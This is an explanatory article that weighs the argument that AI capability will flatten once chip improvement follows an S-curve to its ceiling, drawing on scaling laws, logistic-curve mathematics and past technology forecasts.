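# Diminishing returns in AI scaling and the S-curve argument about computer hardware

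## The argument that AI progress will flatten when chips stop improving

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved since the early 2010s largely because developers have used far more computation to train them. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*, a 2023 article for general readers, cites an estimate that the computation used to train leading models grew about 100-million-fold between 2012 and 2023. Part of that growth came from better chips, and the rest came from larger budgets and longer training runs.

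Some forecasters and engineers think that chip improvement follows an S-curve, which grows slowly, then fast, then flattens towards a ceiling. They believe the ceiling is close and that AI capability will flatten soon after chips do. This matters most for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do nearly all the valuable work that people do. If the argument is right, AGI is probably a long way off.

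### Computing power and electrical power

Training a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI, mostly involves multiplying and adding up large tables of numbers, as Arena Magazine's *Teaching Sand to Think* explains. The entries in the resulting table do not depend on one another, so a machine can calculate many at once. An ordinary processor (CPU) does only a few things at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed to draw images, has thousands of small calculating units, or cores, that do the same arithmetic side by side. Google builds its own chips for this work, called tensor processing units (TPUs).

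Engineers count the work in floating point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of such operations per second, and it is what "computing power" means here. Training compute is a total, the number of operations that go into making one model. Asterisk gives the relation between the two:

training compute = training time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

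Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak computing power that a real workload achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time fetching numbers from memory and waiting for other chips; Asterisk puts it at 30 to 75% at best. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, running for 100 days at 40% utilisation, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer who wants ten times as much can buy more chips, run them for longer, raise utilisation or use faster chips. The S-curve argument is directly about faster chips and applies to the other options only by extension.

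Training is the long process of adjusting a model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions. Both need chips, but the best chip for training is not always the best for inference.

Electrical power is the rate at which a chip or a data centre uses electrical energy, measured in watts, where one watt is one joule per second. Dividing computing power by electrical power gives energy efficiency, in operations per joule. If a new chip performs twice as many operations per second as the old one but also draws twice as many watts, its computing power has doubled but its energy efficiency is unchanged.

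Designers can make a chip faster by packing its transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, more tightly, or by using a larger piece of silicon, which has room for more of them. The size of that piece is called the die area and is measured in square millimetres. Designers can also get more operations per second by lowering the precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Lower precision makes the arithmetic rougher, so two FLOP/s figures are comparable only at the same precision.

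### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. Technologies follow S-curves.
2. AI capability has grown because computing power has grown, and it has grown with diminishing returns: each further unit of computing brings less improvement than the one before.
3. Chip designers now gain mainly by raising the electrical power that a chip draws and the amount of silicon in it.
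4. Those gains will run out, and nothing will replace them.
5. The flattening of AI capability is therefore near, or already visible.

Premise 1 is a generalisation about technology, and people who accept it do not always draw the same conclusion. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025), an essay by a scientist who set up a GPU computing centre at Berkeley Lab, states that "every technology hits a wall" but argues that constraints do not end progress. Limits on GPU memory led engineers to find new ways of spreading work across machines, and the essay's author expects the limits of AI scaling to lead them to efficiency and new designs. Someone can therefore accept premise 1 and still reject premise 4.

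Premise 2 leads to a plateau, a lasting end to improvement, only in combination with the later premises. Asterisk cites a 2020 finding by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, that ten times the compute lowers a model's prediction error by about 11%. Suppose, for simplicity, that each tenfold increase in training compute raises capability by one step, and that all steps are the same size. If compute grows tenfold every two years, a step arrives every two years and progress looks steady, although each step takes ten times as much compute as the last. If growth then slows to tenfold every ten years, a step arrives once a decade. This slowdown comes entirely from the supply of compute, because the relation between compute and capability has not changed.

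The argument that AI progress will flatten depends on chips as well as on diminishing returns from compute. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) states that progress depends on both how steeply error falls with compute and how fast hardware, algorithms and systems can keep doubling their efficiency. The paper also acknowledges that there is not yet an agreed rate for those doublings.

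The argument depends mostly on premises 3 and 4. If chips get faster only by using more power and more silicon, then electricity bills and chip size limit how much faster they can get. Premise 4 is a much broader claim than premise 3 because it has to rule out every substitute, including other chip designs, better software, lower precision, and using many more chips.

Premise 5 is a claim about data, so it needs a measure of capability. Two measures are in common use.

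- The time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours.
- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model that Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, computes from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Because it pools many benchmarks, it allows comparison between models released years apart, when any one test would be too hard for the older model or too easy for the newer.

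### Who has made the argument

Predictions that chips will stop improving are much older than the current AI boom. Most concern Moore's law, the observation by Gordon Moore of Intel that the number of transistors on a chip for the same price doubled about every two years. By 2021, when *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* appeared, belief in the law's survival already seemed a minority view. The post lists Jensen Huang, the head of the GPU maker NVIDIA, and the semiconductor industry's own planning body among the doubters.

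In *Predicting GPU Performance*, published by Epoch AI in December 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu made a quantitative version of this argument. They fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the progress. They then set a limit on each. The model assumes that transistors stop shrinking at around the size of a silicon atom, about 0.7 nanometres. Designers can keep adding cores for a while by giving each core fewer transistors, but once each has the fewest it can work with, projected performance stops rising. The median dates for the two limits are 2030 and 2033, and the model projects that GPU performance will plateau between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit precision.

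That forecast covers a single chip of the present type. It leaves out stacked (three-dimensional) chips and NVIDIA's specialised matrix units, called tensor cores. It also has little to do with premise 3, because the progress it predicts comes from miniaturisation. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu did consider die area, and judged that larger GPUs might raise performance without raising price-performance, the computing power per dollar of hardware.

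The same month, a newsletter post, *Will machines ever rule the world?*, reported the forecast along with remarks from NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. Its author had talked there with "a few GPU researchers", who thought computing power "will hit a peak", which would make AGI nearly impossible. They added that the newer chips from Google and Tesla were not necessarily better than NVIDIA's and mainly let the companies avoid paying NVIDIA's fourfold markup.

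Premise 3 does not appear in these remarks, although people sometimes trace it to them. Nobody in the post or the discussion beneath it attributes to the engineers a claim that chips improve by drawing more electrical power or using more silicon. One commenter expects computing to use more energy in future, but that is a different point and not the engineers'. The post's author, replying there, rejects the conclusion about AGI and takes from the engineers only that limits on GPUs weaken the case that scaling alone will be enough. The remarks are weak evidence because they are one person's paraphrase of a handful of unnamed people, with no reasons given.

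The post also confuses a total with a rate. It compares the ceiling of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with an estimate by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra that AGI needs about 10²⁹ "FLOP/s", and concludes that AGI is much further away. But the post derives the larger number from the computation of a whole human lifetime, which is a total. About three million chips at that ceiling would perform 10²⁹ FLOP in a year at full utilisation. That would be an enormous project, but the comparison does not show a gap of fourteen orders of magnitude.

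Brian Chau made the most explicit S-curve version of the argument in 2023, in a three-part series on diminishing returns in machine learning. He wrote partly for effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and said they overestimated the speed of AI progress. He argued that each method behind recent progress follows "a peaking S-curve" and has either stagnated or probably will within ten years. He put the probability of AGI by 2043 below 5%.

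Chau treats parallelization, doing many calculations at once, as the most important source of past hardware gains. He describes a move from CPUs to GPUs, then to software that lets programmers control GPUs closely (NVIDIA's CUDA, from 2007), and then to instruction sets and chips made for machine learning in the mid-2010s. Much of the gain came from removing waste. He compares the older arrangement to a nuclear power station that uses all its output to run a giant flashlight, which shines on solar panels that supply the public. Removing the flashlight brings a huge improvement, but engineers can do it only once. After that, they can only tune for particular operations, which puts a new kind of model at a disadvantage at first because nobody has tuned anything for it yet.

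Once those savings are gone, he argues, parallelization mostly spreads the same work over more machines, and money becomes the constraint. He cites the industry analysts SemiAnalysis, who estimate that training a model with one trillion parameters would cost about $300 million and take about three months on 100,000 NVIDIA A100 chips. They estimate that a model with ten trillion would cost about $30 billion and take more than two years, even on a million A100s.

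Chau's argument does not rely on Moore's law. In an aside, he calls the emphasis on it a pet peeve and says that most hardware gains in machine learning came from "completely unrelated developments in the organization of specialized hardware used for parallelization". He and Epoch AI both expect GPU progress to level off, but they disagree about what had been driving it. He also groups speed, speed per watt and speed per dollar together because he thinks they are extremely unlikely to drift far apart. That is hard to reconcile with premise 3, that computing power keeps rising because wattage does.

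Other writers start from the electricity supply. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, written before GPT-5's release, assumes that training GPT-5 would need 250,000 GPUs and about 250 megawatts. A successor with ten times as many GPUs would then need 2.5 gigawatts, and building the infrastructure might take several years. In this version of the argument, the speed of building power supplies and data centres limits scaling. This limit would apply even if chips kept improving at their usual rate, and it suggests a temporary slowdown more than a plateau.

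Tim Dettmers's *Why AGI Will Not Happen* revived the hardware case in December 2025 and comes closest to making the full argument. Dettmers is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University known for work on running models at low precision. He later disclosed that an AI model had produced over 95% of the essay's text, mostly from his dictation. He argues that steady improvement in any field needs exponentially growing resources. In AI, he says, exponential improvement in GPUs used to offset this growth, but GPUs have stopped improving in any way that matters, and he expects only one or perhaps two more years of scaling. He attributes the slowdown to memory. Smaller transistors make calculation more efficient, but moving numbers across a chip still takes a lot of time and energy, so extra FLOP/s go to waste if the memory cannot supply data fast enough.

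Dettmers also requires more of AGI than Chau did. Chau cites a definition from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, under which AGI must be able to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Dettmers insists that AGI must include physical work, which he thinks robots will mostly not do economically. His "never" and Chau's "below 5% by 2043" are therefore not quite forecasts of the same event.

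Dan Fu, who leads Together AI's work on low-level GPU software, replied within a week in a post summarised in the company's *Research POV* (2025). Fu argues that developers vastly underuse the chips they already have, and that designing software and hardware together could bring another tenfold gain in performance. Together AI sells computing services for AI, so it has an interest in that answer. Fu and Dettmers debated the question in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Dettmers stressed the burden of moving data through memory, while Fu stressed the unused performance of current chips.

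## What an S-curve is and when it predicts a ceiling

Nobody disputes premise 1 in the sense that all growth eventually meets some limit. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, gives the example of bacteria, which multiply exponentially until they reach the side of the dish. The essay concedes that the real question is when growth flattens, since a limit that applied only after AI had consumed the universe's resources would be "a bit too late for us". Its author expects the limit near the level of human knowledge, give or take an order of magnitude. A commenter beneath the essay also expects an S-curve, but thinks it will level off far above human ability. Premise 1 is compatible with both views because it doesn't specify how high the ceiling is.

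### The logistic equation

The standard S-curve is the logistic curve, and it comes from a small change to the equation for exponential growth. Let A be the quantity that grows and t be time. If A grows in proportion to its own size, then

dA/dt = kA

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A changes, and k is a constant that sets how fast A grows. With k at about 0.69 per year, A doubles every year, and the equation has no term that slows this growth.

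The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gets the logistic curve by subtracting one term:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling. The term kA is the same exponential growth as before, and kA²/K is a drag on that growth, such as overcrowding in a population. The drag depends on the square of A, so it starts out tiny. It cancels 1% of the growth when A is 1% of the ceiling, and half of the growth when A is half the ceiling. When A reaches K, the two terms are equal and growth stops. Growth per year is greatest at the inflection point, where A is half of K.

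The equation becomes easy to solve if one tracks 1/A instead of A. The gap between 1/A and 1/K then shrinks exponentially at the rate k. Call that gap 1/E. Since 1/E shrinks exponentially, E grows exponentially, and

1/A = 1/E + 1/K, which rearranges to A = E / (1 + E/K)

E is the exponential that A would have followed with no ceiling. When E is a tenth of the ceiling K, A equals E divided by 1.1, so the S-curve is only 9% below the exponential. The gap doesn't reach a factor of two until E equals K, which is the inflection point.

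### Why early data barely constrain the ceiling

Two imaginary technologies both start at about 1 and double every year at first. One has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of 10,000.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 | 31.9 |
| 7 | 128 | 113 | 126 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 891 | 4,503 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 985 | 8,676 |

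In year 5 the two technologies differ by only 3%, even though one has a ceiling ten times as high. A measurement error of 10% would hide the difference until about year 7. In practice the ceilings are even harder to tell apart, because the forecaster must also estimate k from the same data. A technology with no ceiling that doubled every 12.1 months would also reach 31 in year 5.

In principle, a forecaster could detect a ceiling earlier from growth rates. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate is k(1 − A/K), where A is the current level, K is the ceiling and k is the growth rate when A is near zero. This rate falls in a straight line as A rises, so the forecaster could estimate K by extending the line to zero. But each growth rate is calculated from the difference between two uncertain measurements, so it is noisier than either of them.

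The date of the inflection is less uncertain than the height of the ceiling. The technology with the lower ceiling reaches its inflection point around year 10, and the other a little after year 13. Raising the ceiling tenfold always delays the inflection by 3.3 doublings, whatever the original ceiling. That is nearly seven years at the Moore's law rate of one doubling every two years, and about a year for something that doubles every four months. When growth is fast, even a much higher ceiling does not postpone the slowdown for long. But the technology still ends up ten times better, and that final level is what matters for questions such as whether AI will reach a given level of ability.

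Data from beyond the inflection point give a much better estimate of the ceiling, but only if the forecaster knows which S-curve applies. The logistic curve has its inflection point at 50% of the ceiling, while the Gompertz curve, another common choice in forecasting, has it at about 37%. If growth is fastest when A is 100, a logistic fit implies a ceiling of 200 and a Gompertz fit implies one of about 272.

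Premise 1 is also compatible with AI progress speeding up before it slows down near a ceiling. Ord mostly studies growth that is faster than exponential, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. He points out that such a model could fit closely for a long time and fail only near some upper bound.

### Effort, time and adoption

People call at least three different graphs "S-curves". In *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*, the consultant Richard Foster popularised the one that managers use. SKMurphy's *Chalk Talk* (2022) explains that it plots performance against research and development effort. Early effort brings little because engineers are still learning what works. Returns then rise, and fall again as the approach nears its limits. A newcomer with a young technology can therefore gain more from each unit of effort than an established firm refining an old one. Farnam Street's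 *Innovation* describes this "attacker's advantage" as the ability to blindside incumbents.

Foster's horizontal axis is effort, while most graphs of AI progress use time. Suppose a technology has reached diminishing returns, and each doubling of total effort adds ten points of performance. If total effort doubles every year, performance rises by ten points a year and the graph against time is a straight line. If yearly spending then stays fixed, each doubling takes longer than the one before and the line flattens, although the return on each doubling has not changed. The shape of a graph against time therefore depends on both the technology and how much people spend on it.

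The S-curve of adoption plots the share of people who use a product. It has a definite ceiling, because eventually everyone who wants the product has it. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the same pattern in epidemics, where cases multiply until most people have caught the disease and few are left to infect. In both cases, the drag term in the logistic equation represents the people who are no longer available. A forecaster can count the population beforehand and so knows roughly where the ceiling is. Chip speed and AI model ability have no such population to count, so the success of S-curves in forecasting epidemics does not carry over to them.

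The choice of vertical axis can create an S-curve too. Suppose an AI system improves steadily, with its odds of answering a typical test question correctly tripling every year. Starting from odds of one to nine, its yearly scores are 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 96%. These scores form an S-curve only because they can't exceed 100%. On a harder test, where the odds are 81 times lower, the same system scores only 25% in the year it gets 96% on the easier one. Its progress seems to level off on the easier test just as it enters the steepest part of the curve on the harder one.

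A technology can also reach a real plateau on one measure while it keeps improving on others. In a November 2024 Taipei Times column that applied the S-curve to AI, Parmy Olson noted that passenger planes are barely faster than they were in the 1960s but far more fuel-efficient, safer and cheaper to run. She argued that AI models were levelling off in the same way, and that developers would turn to new methods and to qualities such as safety.

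### Successive S-curves

Astral Codex Ten describes the history of the air speed record as three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it neared its limits and then gave way to a better one. Propellers work badly as aircraft approach the speed of sound. Jet engines avoid the problem by compressing air, burning fuel in it and pushing the exhaust out the back. A ramjet needs no compressor because the aircraft's speed compresses the air.

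The airspeed record has stood at about 3,530 km/h since July 1976, when an SR-71 Blackbird set it using jet engines that worked partly like ramjets at top speed. Astral Codex Ten says the record plateaued because this type of engine had reached its limit and nobody had enough reason to pay for the next type.

Even this ceiling depends on counting only aircraft with air-breathing engines. A pilot flew the X-15 rocket plane at 7,270 km/h in October 1967, nearly nine years before the SR-71's record flight. A correct estimate of the top speed for air-breathing engines would have been too low by a factor of two as an estimate for all piloted aircraft.

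The record across several generations, which forecasters call the envelope, need not look like an S-curve. If a new generation takes over every ten years, with a ceiling ten times as high as the last, each curve flattens but the envelope rises tenfold per decade, which is exponential growth with a wobble at each handover. If each new ceiling were higher by a fixed amount instead, the envelope would be roughly a straight line. If the gaps between generations grew longer, the envelope would rise more slowly. Its shape depends on how regularly successors arrive and how much better they are, which nobody can learn from the current generation's curve.

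Moore's law has behaved like such an envelope. Olson recalls that critics regularly declared it dead just before a manufacturing breakthrough pushed it forward again. Brian Chau's argument is also best read as a claim about successors, since he doubts that anything comparable will follow past hardware gains. He may be right, but the evidence would have to come from the candidates for the next generation, because we would expect the earlier gains to level off whether or not another generation is coming.

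### How past technologies improved

In two papers published in 1992, Clayton Christensen tested whether the S-curve helped managers in the disk drive industry to plan. In the paper on components, he found that parts followed S-curves, but that the curves flattened differently from firm to firm. Some firms got far more out of an existing technology than others. He suggested that progress sometimes stops because a firm has forecast that the technology is mature and moved its engineers elsewhere.

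The companion paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992), deals with architecture, the way the parts fit together. Christensen found that new firms had an attacker's advantage in architecture but not in components. The two papers cover a single industry, so they cannot establish how common these patterns are, but they show that a curve can flatten because of a firm's decisions as well as physics. The economist Joshua Gans reaches a similar view from theory. He treats the S-curve as a range of possible outcomes rather than a fixed property of the technology, and the outcome depends on how far a start-up explores new options or exploits what it has.

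Later researchers compared many technologies at once. Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis reported in 2005 that 14 technologies from four markets did not follow a single S-curve, and that performance stayed flat for long periods and then jumped. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012), they and two statisticians assembled 804 technology-years of data on 25 technologies in six markets. They proposed a model called Step And Wait, in which a technology improves in jumps of varying size with waits of varying length between them, and compared it with eight other models, including exponential and S-shaped ones.

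Step And Wait predicted better than traditional methods such as the Gompertz curve. Moore's law did not do well as a general rule either, since it did not hold for every technology even within a single market. The researchers had an obvious interest in their own model, but they gave the smooth curves some of the same extra information, such as the number of competing technologies, to make the comparison fairer. They also found that technologies with long average waits continued to improve in large steps. This makes a plateau hard to identify, because a long wait looks just like the top of an S-curve until the next step comes.

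The broadest of these tests looked at cost. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected data on the price or cost and the production of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They compared six formulas for how the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit falls. Two of the formulas matter most here:

- Moore's law, in a generalised form, has cost fall by a fixed percentage every year.
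- Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, has cost fall by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles.

The researchers tested the formulas by hindcasting. They picked a year in the past, fitted each formula only to the data before it, and compared the resulting forecast with what happened afterwards. They repeated this for every possible starting year and every technology. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. Their results were similar because production of most of the technologies grew roughly exponentially, and in that case the two laws predict nearly the same thing.

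Under Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage each time total production doubles. If production stops growing exponentially, each doubling takes longer than the last. A factory with constant yearly output, for example, doubles its first year's total by the end of year 2, then doubles it again by the end of years 4, 8 and 16. On a graph against time, the improvement seems to approach a limit, even though the law contains none. A slowdown in chip progress could likewise come from slower growth in the industry.

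None of the six formulas has a ceiling, and several of them forecast reasonably well. This is limited evidence against assuming that a flattening is near, because Nagy and colleagues did not test an S-curve and so did not show that one would have done worse. They also measured unit cost rather than machine capability.

One of their results is a reason for caution when fitting S-curves. Of the six formulas, the one from the economist William Nordhaus combined Wright's law with Moore's. It fitted past data well but made such large and inconsistent errors on new data that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. They took this as a sign of overfitting, in which a flexible formula matches random variation in the data. A logistic curve carries a similar risk because it is an exponential with one more number to estimate, the ceiling, and early data contain very little information about that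 number.

Even a good formula leaves a wide range of outcomes. In 2013 Nagy and colleagues projected that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they projected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model cost as a random walk with a downward drift, and they tested the model on 53 technologies. In it, cost tends to fall at a steady percentage rate, but random shocks raise or lower it every year. Several bad years in a row can therefore occur without any change in the long-run trend.

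### Forecasts that expected a flattening too soon

Official projections of solar power are the best-known case. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a chart by the researcher A.E. Hoekstra that compares successive editions of the International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* with actual solar installation. Edition after edition projected that installation would level off or even dip from about the year of publication, but it kept growing. The agency presents its outlooks as scenarios that depend on government policy, not as plain forecasts, which excuses some of the error but doesn't explain why the errors all went the same way.

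This case concerns adoption, where the case for using S-curves is strongest. The world's demand for electricity is finite, so solar installation must flatten one day, but the projections got the date wrong. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extrapolating trends, describes a similar problem with cost forecasts. In a 2021 comparison covering six energy technologies, expert forecasts and formulas based on Moore's and Wright's laws all tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

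According to Astral Codex Ten, the United Nations has repeatedly projected that birth rates in countries with a steady decline were about to start falling more slowly, and the decline continued. The blog's main example of this mistake is a Wharton team that fitted flattening curves to AI time horizons in early 2026, shortly before the next model exceeded the team's projection.

These cases come from a blog post written to collect them, so they show that forecasters can declare too early that a curve is flattening, not that they usually do. Examples of the opposite mistake would also be easy to collect. For instance, anyone who predicted in 1976 that the air speed record would keep rising at its earlier pace would have been wrong for fifty years.

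Extrapolation has also had successes with chips. The same *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* review describes researchers who fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the counts up to 2018, with all the actual values falling within their prediction intervals. Four years is a short test, but many people were already predicting the end of Moore's law at the time.

### Estimating a ceiling from its cause

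A forecaster who understands what drives a trend can predict it better than any of these fitted curves. For an epidemic, that means knowing how fast the disease spreads, how quickly patients recover and how many people can still catch it. Astral Codex Ten suggests that for air speed, an engineer could have worked out the top speed of the last engine type, and an economist could have predicted that no country would pay to replace it. The forecast needed both, because the engineer alone could not have known whether another engine type would follow.

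For a trend whose causes are completely unknown, the same post recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the trend will last about as long again as it already has. An observer has probably not arrived at a special moment, such as the very end. If the present is a random point in the life of a trend that has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least another t years is T/(T + t). The post dates the era of AI scaling from 2019, which makes T seven years. By this formula, the trend has an even chance of lasting seven more years and a 22% chance of ending within two.

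The rule is a useful check on the claim that a flattening must be close simply because flattenings happen, but it is weak as a forecast. Its result depends on the start date chosen, and someone who began with Moore's original observation in 1965 would give the trend in chips decades more. The present may not be a random moment either, since people tend to ask whether a trend is ending when they have already seen signs of trouble. The rule also leaves out what engineers know about the causes of progress in chips, including how small a transistor can get, how large a die can be and how much heat a chip can shed.

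Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's 2022 forecast used knowledge of this kind. They derived their ceiling from limits on transistors and cores rather than from the bend in a curve, so others can check each assumption separately. Premise 4, that the gains in chips will run out and nothing will replace them, needs an equally specific account.

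## Diminishing returns from scaling AI models

Few people in the field dispute premise 2's claim about diminishing returns. They disagree about how quickly the returns shrink and whether better algorithms make up for it.

### The scaling law

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Its prediction error, called the loss, is high when the model gave little probability to the token that came next. Formally, the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is that probability. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to the model's size, data or training compute.

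The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla. A group of economists, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, still treat it as the basic model of training:

error = irreducible part + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The irreducible part remains however large N and D become, because nobody can predict text perfectly; even someone with perfect English cannot know what name a novelist will give the next character. DeepMind's fit put the irreducible part at 1.69, with a = 406, b = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

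DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a model ten times as large with ten times the data needs 100 times the compute. Its error would be 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. That is only 6% lower in total, though the error above 1.69, which is the only part scaling can reduce, would fall by half.

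OpenAI's 2020 result, an 11% fall in error for ten times the compute, comes from a simpler law in which error is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute (10^−0.05 is about 0.89). If the reducible error follows that law, halving it takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. The Chinchilla values imply an exponent of about 0.15, so halving it takes only about 100 times the compute. The exponents differ partly because OpenAI's formula has no irreducible term, so its small exponent describes the total error, a large part of which cannot fall. The popular "million times" figure is therefore correct for an exponent of 0.05, but it may greatly overstate the compute needed to halve the reducible error.

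Returns diminish at every point on either curve. With the 0.05 exponent, if the reducible error is 1.00 at one unit of compute, the next nine units lower it by 0.109 and the 90 after that lower it by 0.097. On average, each of those 90 units reduces the error by about an eleventh as much as each of the nine did.

In a November 2024 Econlib post, *The Importance of Diminishing Returns*, the economist Scott Sumner compared training AI models to reading economics textbooks. He argued that someone who has absorbed ten good ones would not know even twice as much after another hundred. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI scaling, agreed in a comment but said that returns had diminished from the start, and that AI developers had already measured this in detail and designed their models around it.

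Progress stayed steady because the inputs grew exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. They find that a model's score on the ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or 15 points for each tenfold increase. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, that growth alone would add about 10 points a year. The 6.5-point figure comes from comparing models, and the larger ones also tend to be newer, so it may include some of the benefit of better algorithms.

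### A known curve, a shortfall and a ceiling

People use "diminishing returns" for three situations. In the first, each tenfold increase in compute brings the gain that the known scaling curve predicts. In the second, the gain is smaller than predicted. In the third, performance is approaching a plateau that no amount of compute can pass. Gwern, in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, reserves the term for results worse than an extrapolation of the known scaling laws.

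The table gives an invented example of each, with error starting at 100. In the second column, the exponent halves after the first tenfold increase. In the third, error cannot go below 80.

| Training compute | Known curve | Worse than the curve | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10× | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| 100× | 79 | 84 | 84 |
| 1,000× | 71 | 79 | 82 |
| 10,000× | 63 | 75 | 81 |

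A developer who has scaled up a hundredfold can see that something has gone wrong in the last two cases but cannot tell them apart. To distinguish them, the developer would have to scale up another hundredfold, at a hundred times the cost.

A genuine shortfall can have several causes. When news reports in late 2024 described disappointing large models, Gwern listed some possibilities in comments at Econlib. The training run might have failed for technical reasons. The developer might have used only ten times the compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. The model might predict text as well as expected but do no better on benchmarks, or do better on benchmarks without users finding it more useful. A run that was too small would not be evidence against the scaling law, but a model that predicted text better without becoming more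 capable would undermine the whole case for scaling.

In the Chinchilla formula, error can never fall below 1.69. A shortage of data would raise that floor. If developers could find no more than 1.4 trillion tokens, the data term would stay at 0.163, and even an infinitely large model would have an error of about 1.85. Gwern thinks that claims of such a shortage came much too early. He points out that developers between 2020 and 2022 reported training on a few million books, while Google Books holds closer to a few hundred million. Developers could also license archives, pay people to write, or use models to generate and filter text. These sources cost more than copying the open web, so spending on data may also have diminishing returns.

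### From prediction error to useful ability

An error of 1.94 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%. That probability rises to 16% at an error of 1.81 and would reach 18% at the floor of 1.69. These gains alone seem too small to justify paying for 100 times the compute.

A model's average error is a poor measure of what it has learned, because it covers every token, and most tokens test grammar and common phrases. A token in the last line of a mathematical proof counts no more than a comma. A model could therefore learn to do proofs while its average error fell very little.

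Small improvements in accuracy on each step also produce large improvements on long tasks. Suppose a model fails at 1% of steps and one failure ruins the task. It completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. Halving the failure rate to 0.5% raises that to 61% and doubles the length of task the model completes half the time, from 69 steps to 138. On a one-step test, the same improvement would raise the score only from 99% to 99.5%.

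In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers (2026) describes testing a small open model with eight billion parameters in 2024 on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs in real software. The model fixed almost none of them. It often copied function names slightly wrong, so its commands failed. Dettmers added a fuzzy search that matched each misspelt name to the nearest real one, and the model's score rose from 0% to 7%. Making sure that it always closed its commands properly raised the score to 14%. Further repairs took it to 24%, close to the 25% of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o at the time, although none of these changes made the model better at predicting text.

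A fall in prediction error can also bring little improvement in useful abilities. The model may be improving on tokens that no user cares about, or the task may depend on something that rarely appears in the training text. Models of different sizes with the same error tend to do about equally well on other tasks, so error and ability are linked, but researchers have found tasks where ability appears suddenly and some where it gets worse before it gets better. The scaling law forecasts prediction error, and nobody has an equally reliable law for the abilities that matter in the AGI debate. The best substitute so far is the nearly linear relationship between ECI and the logarithm of compute, which is a pattern in past data that no theory explains.

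### The cost of each further step

Dettmers extends this arithmetic to every field with his principle that linear progress needs exponentially growing resources. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar findings by economists that steady growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. Dettmers himself left the study of low-precision arithmetic in August 2024, partly because he thought it was reaching diminishing returns.

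But we can't tell from the principle when the resources will run out. Chips kept improving for decades under the same principle because the industry kept growing. Dettmers's own change of field is also a counterexample. His small team, which started with 32 GPUs, developed a training method for coding models whose basic version costs $500 to run and, he says, beats the previous best open-source method. A new line of work can bring large gains cheaply, as the earlier discussion of successive S-curves would suggest. But his team relied on a larger model to generate its training data, so someone else had already paid part of the cost.

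In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord argues that the famous charts in OpenAI's 2020 paper make diminishing returns easy to miss. The charts show error falling in a straight line as compute grows, but both axes are logarithmic and the range of errors is cropped to fit. On ordinary axes, the line would drop and then run almost flat. Ord compares scaling to an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Computer scientists would not call it great progress if researchers merely kept lowering that algorithm's constant factor.

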